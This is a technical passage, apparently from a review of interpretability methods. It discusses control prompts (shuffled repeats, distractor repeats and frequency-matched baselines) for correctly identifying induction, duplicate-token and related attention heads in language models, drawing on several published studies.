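The cut-off in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows how much difference this makes. The paper sorts heads into six classes, including induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads. For each class, it divides a head's attention to the target position by the share that position would get if the head attended evenly to the other positions, and requires a ratio of at least 30. For a start token and two blocks of 50 tokens, the even share is 1/100. A head that always attends 49 positions back would have a ratio of 100 on the intact repeat, and the method would label it an induction head because no other class covers that distance. On shuffled repeats with token-matched scoring, its ratio would be about 2.

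The shuffled repeat leaves other false positives, such as copy-suppressing heads, which attend exactly as induction heads do on both prompts. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a high prefix-matching score alone "robustly flags" induction heads, and that copying scores distinguish them less clearly because copying ability seems to be spread across nearly all heads. But a high prefix-matching score would also flag a copy-suppressing head, so researchers still need to test the head's output. On a shuffled prompt, they should measure the effect on the token that followed the current token's earlier copy, not on the token that actually comes next, because the two usually differ.

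Shuffling also can't expose a duplicate-token head, since every token in the second copy still appears in the first. Replacing the second copy with new tokens would expose it. This matters because "prefix-matching score" doesn't always mean the successor score. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines it as attention from the second A to the first A, which is the previous-occurrence score. So if a paper reported that a head's prefix-matching score stayed high after shuffling, the head could be an induction head or a duplicate-token head, depending on the definition.

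The shuffled repeat is a control for the claim that a head responds to a sequence repeating in order. It also tests whether a high score on the intact prompt came from the constant distance between the two copies. But for the claim that a head attends to whatever followed the earlier copy of the current token, it is another positive prompt, because the pattern A B … A is still there. It also can't distinguish between two circuits that both match a single token. A head that finds the successor through the position of the earlier copy, as in the alternative circuit that Ji-An and colleagues describe, should do as well as one that uses a previous-token head.

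### Pairs that survive the shuffle

A random shuffle usually leaves a little of the original order behind. In the example above, no two neighbouring tokens from the first copy are still next to each other in the same order, but many shuffles would have kept a pair such as B C. A given pair can start at any of $n-1$ places in the second copy, and the other tokens can then take $(n-2)!$ orders. The probability that the pair survives is therefore

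$$\frac{(n-1)\,(n-2)!}{n!} = \frac{1}{n}$$

The first copy contains $n-1$ neighbouring pairs, and the expected number that survive the shuffle is $(n-1)/n$, or about one per prompt whatever the length of the block. The number of surviving pairs roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. For $n = 50$, about 37.5% of shuffles have no surviving pairs.

In a block of 50, one surviving pair among 49 hardly affects an average, but short blocks are affected much more. When $n = 5$, an average of 0.8 pairs out of four survive, or one fifth. Researchers should exclude surviving pairs if the blocks are short, if there are only a few prompts, or if they claim that a head's score falls to zero. With blocks of 50 or more and many prompts, they can keep the pairs and compare the result with the expected $1/n$.

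The simplest way to exclude surviving pairs is to redraw the permutation until none remain. At $n = 50$ this takes fewer than three draws on average. Alternatively, a study can keep the shuffle and drop the affected queries, which depend on what it measures. If the pair B C survives, the query at C has a two-token match, so a study of attention should drop C. A study of the model's predictions should drop B, because continuing the old sequence from there happens to give the right answer.

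Tokens that land in their original place cause a separate problem, because a fixed-distance head gets credit for them under token-matched scoring. A random shuffle leaves exactly one such token on average. A floor of zero for both kinds of head requires a permutation with no surviving pairs and no tokens in their original places. For long blocks, roughly one random shuffle in seven meets both conditions.

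### Heads that need a longer match

Given A B C … A B, a two-token matcher attends to C because A B came before it. In a shuffled copy, B almost always follows something other than A. If B follows D, the head's query in effect matches keys preceded by D B, and the first copy has none, so the head attends elsewhere, typically to the start token. A one-token matcher still attends to C because it matches only B.

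Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found two heads in the same layer of GPT-2 small that differ in how long a match they need. They had noticed that features associated with L5H1 mostly became active after at least two tokens had matched, so they measured attention on random tokens. L5H1's successor score rose from below 0.3 after a one-token match to above 0.7 after longer ones, whereas L5H5 already scored about 0.7 after a one-token match.

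They then took natural examples of longer matches from the training data and replaced one token in each, turning A B C … A B into A B C … X B. The average successor score of L5H1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5 still scored 0.43. Both heads rank near the top on intact repeats, so the usual search hardly distinguishes them.

These results give a rough prediction for a shuffled repeat. Let $r_1$ be a head's average attention to the successor after a one-token match, and $r_2$ its average after a longer match. Then

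$$S_{\text{intact}} = \frac{r_1 + (n-2)\,r_2}{n-1}, \qquad S_{\text{token}} \approx \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right) r_1 + \frac{1}{n}\, r_2$$

For long blocks, the ratio of the shuffled score to the intact score is close to $r_1/r_2$. With $r_1 = 0.3$, $r_2 = 0.7$ and blocks of 50, the score would fall from 0.69 to 0.31. L5H1's score should fall at least that far if the head behaves as it did in the test on random tokens, while L5H5's should change much less. Real heads will often lie between the two ideal cases in the table, so a partial drop is evidence of a preference for longer matches and doesn't necessarily mean the control is faulty.

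A drop like this counts against the claim that L5H1 implements the minimal circuit, which needs only one matching token, but it doesn't make the head a false positive in a search for heads that continue repeated sequences. The replacement test that Kissane and colleagues used is more specific than a shuffle because it changes one earlier token and keeps the distance to the successor the same, whereas a shuffle changes both the preceding tokens and the distance. If a head's score falls on shuffled repeats, replacing a single token is a sensible next test.

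The noun lists in Armeni and colleagues' experiment probably needed longer matches too. The model had to predict each new noun right after a comma, and since commas separated all the nouns in the first list, matching the comma alone couldn't identify the next noun. GPT-2's figure of 2% for identical lists therefore suggests that it also used the noun before the comma.

### Permuted prompts in published work

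*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses a shuffled repeat as a positive prompt. The method splits each weight matrix in GPT-2 small into thousands of simple components and records how strongly each one contributes at each token. To find the components involved in a behaviour, it compares positive tokens, where such a component should be active, with negative tokens, where it should not. A component's score is its average absolute strength on the positive tokens minus its average absolute strength on the negative ones.

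Their induction probe is an intact repeat. Their duplicate-token probe has 60 random tokens followed by a random permutation of the same 60. In both, the second copy supplies the positive tokens and the first copy the negative ones, so four prompts give 240 tokens in each class. They define duplication as a token having occurred before "at no fixed offset", and shuffling removes the fixed offset while keeping the duplicates. About four neighbouring pairs would stay together by chance across the four prompts, too few to matter. A component of L3H0, one of the known duplicate-token heads, ranked first.

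Another version uses names, with 12 first names followed by 120 random draws from the same 12. It tests for repeated names, but it isn't a matched permutation, because each name comes up again an average of ten times.

The induction and duplicate-token probes overlap. On the intact repeat, every token in the second copy is both a duplicate and part of a repeated sequence, so a component that detects duplicates could score highly on the induction probe. On the permuted repeat, a one-token induction head still finds its match, so a component that carries its output could score highly on the duplicate-token probe. Cao and colleagues identify four components in L5H5 that rank second, fifth, sixth and seventh on the induction probe among those that read substantially from that head. Those ranks alone don't establish that the components respond to token order.

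A direct comparison between the two second copies would test this:

$$\Delta_c = \overline{|e_c|}_{\text{intact second copy}} - \overline{|e_c|}_{\text{shuffled second copy}}$$

Here $\overline{|e_c|}$ is the average absolute strength of component $c$ over the tokens in that copy. The difference should be near zero for a component that responds to duplicates or one-token matches, and positive for one that depends on a longer match or a constant distance. Unlike either original probe, this comparison uses tokens from the same part of the prompt, so a component doesn't score higher just because it is more active later in a text.

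Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, randomize a different part of the prompt. They repeat one random token, the anchor, several times with a run of random filler tokens after each occurrence, and end the prompt with the anchor. They then measure the probability that the model gives to each token that followed an earlier anchor. They call this a permutation, but they draw new fillers for every prompt, typically 5,000 prompts per condition. Within each run they draw the fillers without replacement from the same pool, so every position has the same distribution of tokens. If the model on average prefers the token after the anchor to the others, particular words can't explain the preference.

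All seven models tested, four transformers and three with state-space or recurrent designs, gave higher probabilities to the tokens right after the anchors. The increase depended on where in the prompt the anchor had occurred. It was larger for later occurrences in Mistral and for earlier ones in Falcon-Mamba.

They then removed the 1, 10, 50 or 100 heads with the highest induction scores from each of the four transformers and compared the effect with removing the same number of random heads. In 13 of 16 comparisons, removing the high-scoring heads reduced the average probability of the tokens after the anchors more than removing random heads did. The three exceptions came from removing one head in Qwen and one or ten in Gemma. The median difference was only 0.000035, although the probabilities themselves were often around 0.001 or less.

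This design controls for the content of the filler, but every prompt still contains an anchor, its successor and a later anchor, so all of them are positive prompts for induction. The study also used the permutation only when measuring the model's output. It chose which heads to remove using the induction scores of Ji-An and colleagues, which come from intact repeats, so a head that attends at a fixed distance could still have scored highly.

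## Distractor repeats

A distractor repeat is a repetition that does not determine the correct answer. Unlike shuffling, adding one to a prompt leaves the relevant sequence intact. It should not change the behavior of a head that responds to one particular match, but a head that responds to repetition in general may also respond to the distractor.

Unlike a distractor repeat, filler text adds distance without repeating any tokens. In A B E F G H A, the four tokens in the middle are filler. The prompt A B C F C H A is just as long, but C repeats. If a head does worse on the second prompt, distance can't be the reason.

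In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj and colleagues put both filler and distractors into one prompt. The prompt contains five short episodes, each made of a unique context token, an anchor token that all five share, and a unique target. Filler of 200 random tokens separates the episodes, and the prompt ends with the context token and anchor of one of them. The other four episodes are distractors because they repeat the anchor with the wrong target. The four transformers usually gave the right target the highest probability, but the wrong targets often had smaller peaks. When they removed the heads with the highest induction scores, the probability often spread more evenly over the five targets. Removing random heads generally had less effect, although removing 50 or 100 of them sometimes disturbed the predictions too.

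### Three ways to add a distractor

The simplest distractor is an unrelated pair whose first token also repeats, as in A B … C D … C … A, where the dots stand for filler and the correct continuation is B. At the final A, an induction head should attend to B and a duplicate-token head to the first A, just as they would if C occurred only once. A general repetition detector, which responds to any token that has occurred before, would attend to the second C. It couldn't pick out the first C this way, because the vector at that position can't depend on the second C and so can't mark the token as repeated.

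Researchers should score this prompt only at the final A. At the second C, an induction head attends to D and a duplicate-token head attends to the first C. Both are normal responses to a repeated token, so averaging over all queries would wrongly count them as distraction.

Since A still repeats, this is a positive prompt with some competition added. Replacing the final A with a new token turns it into a control. Combining the two changes gives four prompts of the same length:

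| | C occurs once | C repeats |
|---|---|---|
| A repeats | A B … C D … E … A | A B … C D … C … A |
| A occurs once | A B … C D … E … F | A B … C D … C … F |

At the last token, a head that matches the current token should respond to both prompts in the top row and neither in the bottom row. A general repetition detector should respond to every prompt except the one at bottom left. The successor score records only attention to B, so researchers also need to measure attention to the second C.

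Another kind of distractor gives the same cue two successors, as in A B … A C … A. This prompt has no correct answer, and a head that attends to B or C may only be biased toward early or late positions. Adding context gives the prompt a correct answer. In X A B … Y A C … X A, the answer is B, because X precedes both the final A and the A before B. A head that matches two tokens should attend to B, while a one-token induction head has two equally good matches and may divide its attention between B and C. Divided attention is evidence against the claim that the head uses context, but not against the claim that it does one-token induction. A general repetition detector would attend to tokens that had already occurred, such as the second A, regardless of which successor was correct.

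The repeated item can also be one the model should ignore. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is repeated, but the answer is Mary. A head that copies the answer should attend to Mary from the last word. A general repetition detector would attend to the second John, and copying that name would give the wrong answer. But attention to John isn't necessarily a mistake, because a head that steers the model away from answering "John" may also have to attend to that name.

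### Heads that choose between successors

Heads that pass the usual search for induction heads can treat competing successors differently. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and compared the heads in layer 15. Head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition, head 6 to the first, and head 4 about equally to all of them. Head 7 also attended to all the repetitions, but spread its attention over the tokens around each match.

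They then scrambled the third repetition, keeping the same tokens but changing which token followed each one. Heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. A head that matched only the current token would still have found matches there.

A harder test used three contexts, each with the tokens of the phrase in a different order, and presented each context three times, mixed together. Because the contexts shared the same tokens, a head could identify the right successor only from the order. Head 7 attended evenly across the contexts for the first three repetitions, then mostly to successors from the matching context.

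Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version with random tokens. They arranged eight tokens in four different orders and presented each order eight times, for a prompt of 256 tokens. They identified induction heads with the standard two-copy search, then measured how often each head attended to a successor from the right context. Some heads in later layers, which they call adaptive, came to do so. Others in earlier layers, which they call static, attended to successors from any context. The search had accepted both kinds. It had also missed some heads that did attend to the right context, so for this behaviour it produced false negatives as well as false positives.

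The difference also appears in ordinary sentences. One prompt mentions San Antonio and San Francisco, then ends with "San" in a sentence that points to San Antonio. An adaptive head, L19H3, attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static one, L2H3, attended about equally to both. Saanum and colleagues used 16 such sentences and presented the two options in both orders, so a preference for the first or last option could not be mistaken for a correct choice.

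The adaptive heads, which they describe as learning from the prompt, could produce the same results by following one rule throughout. A head that matches several preceding tokens can't find the right context until that context has appeared at least once, so its accuracy would rise as the prompt went on. One of their ablations fits this explanation. After they set the output of L13H4, a previous-token head, to zero, the induction head L14H3 still attended mostly to successors but lost almost all of its preference for those from the right context. A search using prompts with only one successor for each token would probably have missed the damage.

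### What an average hides

An average over heads like these might not describe any of them. Suppose the correct successor comes first in half of the prompts and last in the other half. The table shows four invented heads, each of which puts 0.80 of its attention on the two successors combined. Each cell gives the attention to the correct successor, then to the wrong one.

| Head | Correct one first | Correct one last | Average |
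|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the first | 0.80, 0 | 0, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| Prefers the last | 0, 0.80 | 0.80, 0 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| Divides evenly | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| Uses the context | 0.80, 0 | 0.80, 0 | 0.80, 0 |

The four heads average 0.50 on the correct successor and 0.30 on the wrong one. One head always selects the correct successor and the other three don't use the context, but the average can be mistaken for a mild preference across the group. On a standard prompt with a single successor, all four would score 0.80.

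Averaging over prompts also hides differences between heads. Three have the same average, but only one actually divides its attention. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting results separately for each head and each order of the successors.

Selecting the best heads before averaging has the opposite effect. Saanum and colleagues plot attention curves averaged over the five best-performing heads. These curves are good evidence that adaptive heads exist, but they are not a reliable guide to how common such heads are.

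### Mary, John and a second Mary

The task with Mary and John, called indirect object identification, is the best-studied case in which the repeated item is the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of their examples, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

In this circuit, the duplicate-token heads write the position of the first John into the vector at the second John. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject), acting at the last word of the prompt, read this information and reduce the name movers' attention to the first John, leaving Mary as the name to copy.

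To test what information the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from other prompts. Altering the position information reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as replacing the outputs of the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads mainly pass on the position of the earlier copy, and much less information about which name it was. Wang and colleagues did not have time to examine the weights of the duplicate-token heads to confirm that these heads detect identical tokens and copy positions.

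The original prompts can't show whether duplication itself tells the model which name to avoid, because John is both the only repeated name and the subject of the last clause. Repeating Mary as well separates the two. Wang and colleagues did this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and as a control they inserted the same kind of sentence about John:

| Prompt | Average logit difference | Prefers the wrong name |
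|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The sentence about John adds as much text as the one about Mary but does not increase errors, so the errors depend on which name repeats, not on the extra length.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the model's internals on similar prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. With a second Mary, the model's average logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12, and with a third it fell to 1.23. The model still favoured Mary on average. If it had discarded every repeated name, it would have had no answer, and if it had discarded only the most repeated name, it would have chosen John in the prompts with three Marys. The paper also reports that the model predicts the right name about 89% of the time with a second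 Mary. Converting the average logit difference into a probability for a choice between two names gives the same figure, so it may not be a measured success rate.

The duplicate-token heads responded to both names. L0H1 and L0H10 attended from the second John to the first about as strongly as from the second Mary to the first, and L3H0 showed little preference between the names. The S-inhibition head L8H6 divided its attention roughly equally between the second John and the second Mary, much as a general repetition detector would. Two other S-inhibition heads, L7H3 and L7H9, still attended mainly to the second John, which may be why the model usually got the answer right.

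A duplicate-token head that attends to the earlier Mary is working normally, since it detects repeated names. But repetition identifies the name to avoid only when a single name repeats. When two names repeat, the model must use something else to choose between them, and Nainani and colleagues could explain only part of how it does this. The model did better when Mary came before John, and L2H2, a previous-token head, favoured whichever name came first.

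Their results also show that running controls on an isolated circuit can mislead. To isolate a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with average values. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has paths into the duplicate-token heads only from the second John, so isolating it removes the information that Mary has repeated too. The isolated circuit therefore did better than the whole model, with a logit difference of 2.72 compared with 2.12 for two Marys, and 3.17 compared with 1.23 for three. When Nainani and colleagues restored the paths from the repeated Marys, the circuit's logit differences fell to 1.62 and 0.97, which is much closer to the whole model for three Marys but only slightly closer for two. A distractor test should therefore use the whole model, or at least a circuit that keeps the paths from the distractor.

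### When repeating a word is the right answer

Repeating a word can be correct in one context and redundant in another. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) compares the two cases. A simplified version of its critical condition is "Ana will study in France or Germany this year, or Italy or France next year. She will study in France or Germany or Italy or". The natural completion is "France", because each mention of France belongs to a different year.

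In the control condition, the first sentence becomes a list in which France still occurs twice, such as "Ana keeps thinking about visiting France, Germany and Italy, but especially France". The second sentence stays the same, but another "France" would now add nothing.

Seventy-two percent of the 119 people who saw a critical item first completed it with the repeated word, compared with 28% of the 117 who saw a control item first. Twelve language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters broadly showed the same contrast, though most of those below 400 million did worse.

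Boguraev and colleagues then looked at nine heads in Llama-2-7B that earlier work had identified as the most important for induction. When the model had to supply the last country, these heads attended strongly to the second "France" of the first sentence in the critical condition, but not in the control. "France" occurs twice in the first sentence of both conditions, so its repetition alone doesn't attract these heads. This is evidence that they aren't general repetition detectors.

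The comparison with the control is weaker evidence that the heads respond to whether the repetition is redundant. The control removes both the "or" structure and the separate circumstances, here the two years. Boguraev and colleagues removed both deliberately because the linguistic theory they discuss treats the two as connected. But the change in wording is a problem for a claim about heads. The critical prompt contains "Italy or France" and later ends with "Italy or", so an ordinary induction head that matches two tokens would attend to "France". The control has no earlier "Italy or" to match.

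The other conditions favour this simpler explanation. Changing "Italy or France" to "France or Italy" in the first sentence did not alter its meaning, but the heads attended to "France" much less. The models also repeated the word less often when the order differed, whereas people showed no significant effect of order.

The models do represent the two contexts. When Boguraev and colleagues copied the vector from one mention of a repeated word into an ambiguous mention, the model's next prediction shifted towards the context of the copied mention. This shows that the information is available to the heads, but not that it affects where they attend. A stricter control would keep "Italy or France" while making another "France" redundant, as in "Ana keeps thinking about visiting Germany, and Italy or France, but especially France". If the heads attended to "France" just as strongly there, token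 matching would be enough to explain the result.

### Every earlier token becomes more likely

Researchers sometimes look at the model's output rather than where heads attend, and take a rise in the probability of B after A B … A as a sign of induction. Distractors can also mislead this test, because a token can become more likely just by having appeared earlier.

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this effect contextual entrainment. They put various contexts before a question and measured how likely the model was to answer with a word from the context. Even a single random word became a more likely answer, such as "Promotion" placed before a question about the colour of mangoes. They found the effect in all five models they tested, GPT-2 XL and four versions of Llama. The words typically started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the context could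 multiply these by 10 to 100. Meaning affected the size of the increase, and false statements had more influence than true ones.

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the effect on a word $w$ as a difference in log-probability with and without the context $c$ before the query $q$:

$$\Delta(w) = \log p(w \mid c, q) - \log p(w \mid q)$$

The average of $\Delta(w)$ should be positive for every word in the context. Unlike induction, this effect doesn't require a cue to appear again.

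A raised probability for B is therefore weak evidence of induction. B would also become more likely after A B … E, where A never returns. If researchers compare B with a token that never appeared in the prompt, they could see a fiftyfold difference that induction did not cause. In their experiment with repeated anchors, Bajaj and colleagues more fairly compared the token after each anchor with filler tokens that had also appeared in the prompt. Entrainment alone can't explain the peaks they found right after the anchors.

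Swapping the successors gives a more direct test. The prompts A B … C D … A and A D … C B … A contain the same tokens and end with A, but B follows A only in the first. If the model gives B a higher probability in the first prompt, the presence of B alone isn't the reason. The swap also moves B, so researchers should run both prompts again with the order of the two pairs reversed and average the results.

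Ablation doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a head whose removal makes B less likely may contribute to entrainment. Niu and colleagues searched for such heads in Llama-3.1-8B by training a mask to widen the gap between the correct answer and the distracting one while switching off few heads. For questions about capital cities, the mask selected 36 of the model's 1,024 heads. The distracting context raised the logit of the wrong city by 4.24 with every head working, but by only 0.14 with those 36 switched off.

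They found different sets of heads for different relations, such as capitals and currencies, and concluded that the heads were specific to the task. Zheng and Shi (2026) qualify this conclusion in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They ran a similar search on 19 kinds of relation and removed 80 heads at a time. Removing heads found on a mixture of relations restored the preference for the correct answer slightly more than removing heads found on the relation being tested, with average scores of 1.46 and 1.40, where 1 would exactly undo the distractor's effect. Separate searches also found many of the same heads.

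Some of these shared heads may be induction heads. A typical prompt in the study is "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". An induction head would raise the probability of Tokyo because Tokyo followed the earlier "is", and removing the head would help the model choose Beijing. To distinguish induction heads from entrainment heads, researchers could mention Tokyo in a context that shares no wording with the question. An entrainment head should still make Tokyo more likely, but an induction head would have nothing to match.

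## Frequency-matched baselines

Adding or removing a repetition changes how often a token occurs, which can change how much attention it receives even from a head that matches nothing. A frequency-matched baseline removes this difference by comparing a prompt that contains the structure under test with one that lacks it but whose tokens are equally frequent. "Equally frequent" can mean that the tokens occur equally often in the prompt or that they are equally common in the model's training data. Matching one kind of frequency does not ensure that the other matches. For example, "the" and "zygote" might each occur once in a prompt, but "the" is far more common in the training data.

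### Counts within the prompt

A head that spreads its attention evenly over $T$ positions gives each position $1/T$, so a token that occurs $k$ times receives $k/T$ in total. With $T = 100$, a token that occurs ten times gets 0.10 and a token that occurs once gets 0.01. This tenfold difference looks like a preference for repeated tokens, even though the head isn't matching tokens at all.

This matters little on the standard prompt, where each query has a single target. It matters more when a score sums attention over several copies, as it may on ordinary text or on a prompt that repeats a block many times. Changing the number of distinct tokens at a fixed length also changes $k$.

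Researchers can correct for even attention by dividing the observed attention by $k/T$, the share that $k$ copies would get if a head spread its attention evenly over $T$ positions. With 100 positions, a head that puts 0.30 on ten copies gets a ratio of 3, while a head that puts 0.10 on a single copy gets 10. However, the ratio can never exceed $T/k$. With ten copies, even a head that attends only to the copies reaches just 10, so a cut-off of 30, like the one in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, would reject it. Keeping $k$ the same in both prompts is safer than correcting for it afterwards.

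The following pair does this:

- Positive: C A B D E A B F A
- Control: A C B D A E B F A

Before the final A, both prompts contain two copies each of A and B and one of every other token, with B at positions 3 and 7. The control swaps each earlier A with the token before it, so B follows A only in the positive prompt.

The table shows how much attention idealised heads would pay from the final A, with a start token at position 0:

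| Head | To B, positive | To B, control | To C and E, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even attention | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Favours B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed-distance, 2 back | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate-token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Induction, one-token match | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy-suppressing, one-token match | 1 | 0 | 1 |

B has the same count, identity and position in both prompts, so a head that attends more to B in the positive prompt must be responding to what comes before B. In the control, C and E follow the earlier copies of A, so an induction head should attend to them instead. If a head stops attending to B but does not attend to C and E, it depends on token order in some other way. Like a shuffled repeat, this pair of prompts can't distinguish induction heads from copy-suppressing heads.

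### Predicting from counts and predicting from order

Token counts can also mislead researchers who look at a head's output. A head that attends evenly and copies the tokens it attends to raises each token's logit in proportion to how often the token has occurred, so it can make any token in the prompt more likely. Predicting the next token from these counts is a unigram strategy. An induction head uses a bigram strategy, which counts only the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token.

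Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, show that a simplified two-layer model can carry out either strategy, depending on its weights. If $c$ is the current token, the model's output for a candidate next token $i$ is one of these two counts:

$$\text{unigram: } N(i) \qquad\qquad \text{bigram: } N(c \to i)$$

Here $N(i)$ is the number of times $i$ has occurred so far, and $N(c \to i)$ is the number of times it has come immediately after $c$. The strategies can give different predictions. In the sequence A B C C A B C C C A, C has occurred five times, A three times and B twice, so the unigram strategy gives C the highest probability. The bigram strategy gives B the highest probability, because the sequence ends in A and B followed A both times before. Edelman and colleagues convert bigram counts into probabilities by adding 1 to each and dividing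 by the new total. This gives B a probability of $(2+1)/(2+3) = 0.6$, while A and C get 0.2 each.

They trained small transformers on sequences of 100 symbols, usually with two or three distinct symbols, to see which strategy models learn. Each sequence came from a different Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. A model therefore had to estimate these probabilities from the sequence itself.

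The two-layer models went through three stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. Then they predicted from symbol counts (the unigram strategy), and after a long plateau they switched quickly to predicting from the symbols' order. By the end of training, the two layers attended like the two heads of the minimal induction circuit. Edelman and colleagues call these statistical induction heads, because the attention reflects how often each successor has occurred. One-layer models never did noticeably better than the unigram strategy, even with eight times as much training.

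A model on the plateau already predicts better than chance by using earlier occurrences of the symbols. Researchers who checked only for better-than-chance predictions could conclude that the model had learned induction when it had instead learned to count the symbols.

Edelman and colleagues also tested their models on two kinds of sequence that separate the strategies. In one, every symbol was an independent draw, so the order carried no information. In the other, which is close to an equal-count control, all symbols were equally common in the long run, so the unigram strategy was no better than guessing. Models trained on this second kind learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. This suggests that the unigram strategy had been delaying the bigram one.

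However, the counts in these sequences are equal only in expectation. If there are two symbols and each has a 90% chance of following itself, a symbol's share of a 100-symbol sequence has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. A hand-built pair like the one above matches the counts exactly.

The stages may also occur in a different order in a full language model. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the experiment assumes unlimited data, and Edelman and colleagues leave open how far their findings extend to natural language.

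### Rarity in the training data

Rare tokens are an obvious target for a token-favouring head because they often carry more information than common ones. Suppose a head gives every rare token a raw score 5 higher than every common token, whatever the query is. It reads a prompt with 100 available positions in which a rare word occurs once, then again as the current token, and every other word is common. The earlier copy receives

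$$\frac{e^5}{2e^5 + 98} \approx 0.38$$

of the attention, compared with 0.01 from a head that attends evenly. This looks like strong previous-occurrence attention, but the head would attend to the earlier word just as strongly if the prompt ended with a different rare word. That altered ending is the control it needs.

The standard search is less vulnerable to this kind of head because it averages over all the tokens in the second copy, each of which has a different target. A head that ranks the keys the same way for every query can't favour all of those targets at once. Its attention to the targets sums to at most 1 over all the queries, so its average successor score is at most $1/(n-1)$, or about 0.02 with blocks of 50. Tests that score a single query per prompt, such as the task with Mary and John, are more vulnerable.

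A head can still score higher than this in the standard search if its preference depends on the query, for example if it attends from rare words to rare words and from common words to common words. If a block has ten tokens from each of five frequency ranges, a head that divides its attention evenly among the first-copy tokens in the same range as the current token gets a previous-occurrence score of 0.10. If all 50 tokens came from one range, the score would fall to 0.02.

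This is a reason to draw all the tokens in a prompt, including the filler, from the same frequency range. Excluding the most and least common tokens, as Olsson and colleagues did, narrows the differences in frequency but doesn't remove them. For the altered ending, the replacement word should be as rare as the original. If the replacement were common, a head that attends from rare words to rare words would stop attending to the earlier copy, which would look like evidence that it had been matching tokens.

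### Heads that attend by amino acid

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) documents attention by token type in ESM-3, a protein language model. Its tokens are amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and it predicts a hidden amino acid from those on both sides. There are only 20 standard amino acids, so previous-occurrence attention means very little here. In a random sequence of 200 amino acids, each type occurs about ten times, and a head that attends evenly puts about 0.05 of its attention on each type.

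The task was to fill in an amino acid hidden inside a segment that occurs twice in the protein. The two copies could be identical or differ by substitutions, as repeats in natural proteins often do. ESM-3 gave the right answer for 99.0% of natural proteins with identical copies and 79.0% of those with substitutions.

For the version with substitutions, Pomerants and colleagues found that 149 of the 1,152 heads consistently mattered to the model's answer. They sorted these heads into three groups using seven measures, including how much each head favoured particular amino acids and how well it matched and copied between the two segments. Ninety-nine heads mainly attended a fixed number of positions away, 43 favoured certain amino acids, and only seven were induction heads.

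Some of the 43 heads also scored highly on repeat focus, which measures how much more sharply a head attends to the repeated segments. A search using only this measure could have mislabelled them as repeat detectors. Measuring amino-acid preference prevents this mistake, and so does measuring the heads' effect on the output. As a group, the 43 heads had about a fifth as much direct influence on the model's prediction as the induction heads (8.5 against 40.9 on the same scale).

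These heads are still part of the circuit that Pomerants and colleagues found, so they are false positives only in a search for induction heads. But their search for the circuit was not frequency-matched. To identify important heads, they replaced every amino acid in the intact copy of the segment with its most likely substitute and compared the result with the original protein. This disrupts the match between the two copies, but it also changes how often each amino acid occurs in the protein. A head that responds to one amino acid could therefore have looked important without contributing to repeat detection. They also tried other kinds of replacement. Shuffling the intact copy would disrupt the match while keeping the counts the same.

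### Copying words from four frequency bands

Frequency can also make circuits look different when they do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, investigated this with a task called Literal Sequence Copying. The prompt contains five random tokens, a target, ten other tokens and then the first five again:

$$S_1 \dots S_5\; T\; R_1 \dots R_{10}\; S_1 \dots S_5$$

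The correct next token is $T$. The rule is the same for any choice of tokens, but *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), which introduced the task, found that models copy rare tokens less accurately.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's training data is public, so they could count how often each token occurs in it. They divided the vocabulary into frequency bands and drew every token in a prompt from the same band. The most common tokens in each band were about 3.5 times as frequent as the least common.

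Rare words also tend to be longer, and more of them begin with a capital letter. The study therefore used only whole lowercase words and gave each band the same mix of word lengths. Four bands had enough words left, with 703 in each. A fifth condition, the control, drew from all four bands in proportion to frequency.

The smallest model got 30.1% of answers right in the lowest of the four frequency bands and 67.0% in the highest. A search that used rare tokens in this model could miss a copying head because the model often fails to copy them. The other four models got at least 92.9% right in every band.

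To find the circuits, they used ACDC, an automated method that starts from the full model and considers the connections between its components one by one. For each connection, it replaces the signal with the one from a corrupted prompt and removes the connection if the model's output hardly changes. In the corrupted prompt, five new tokens from the same band replace the second $S_1 \dots S_5$.

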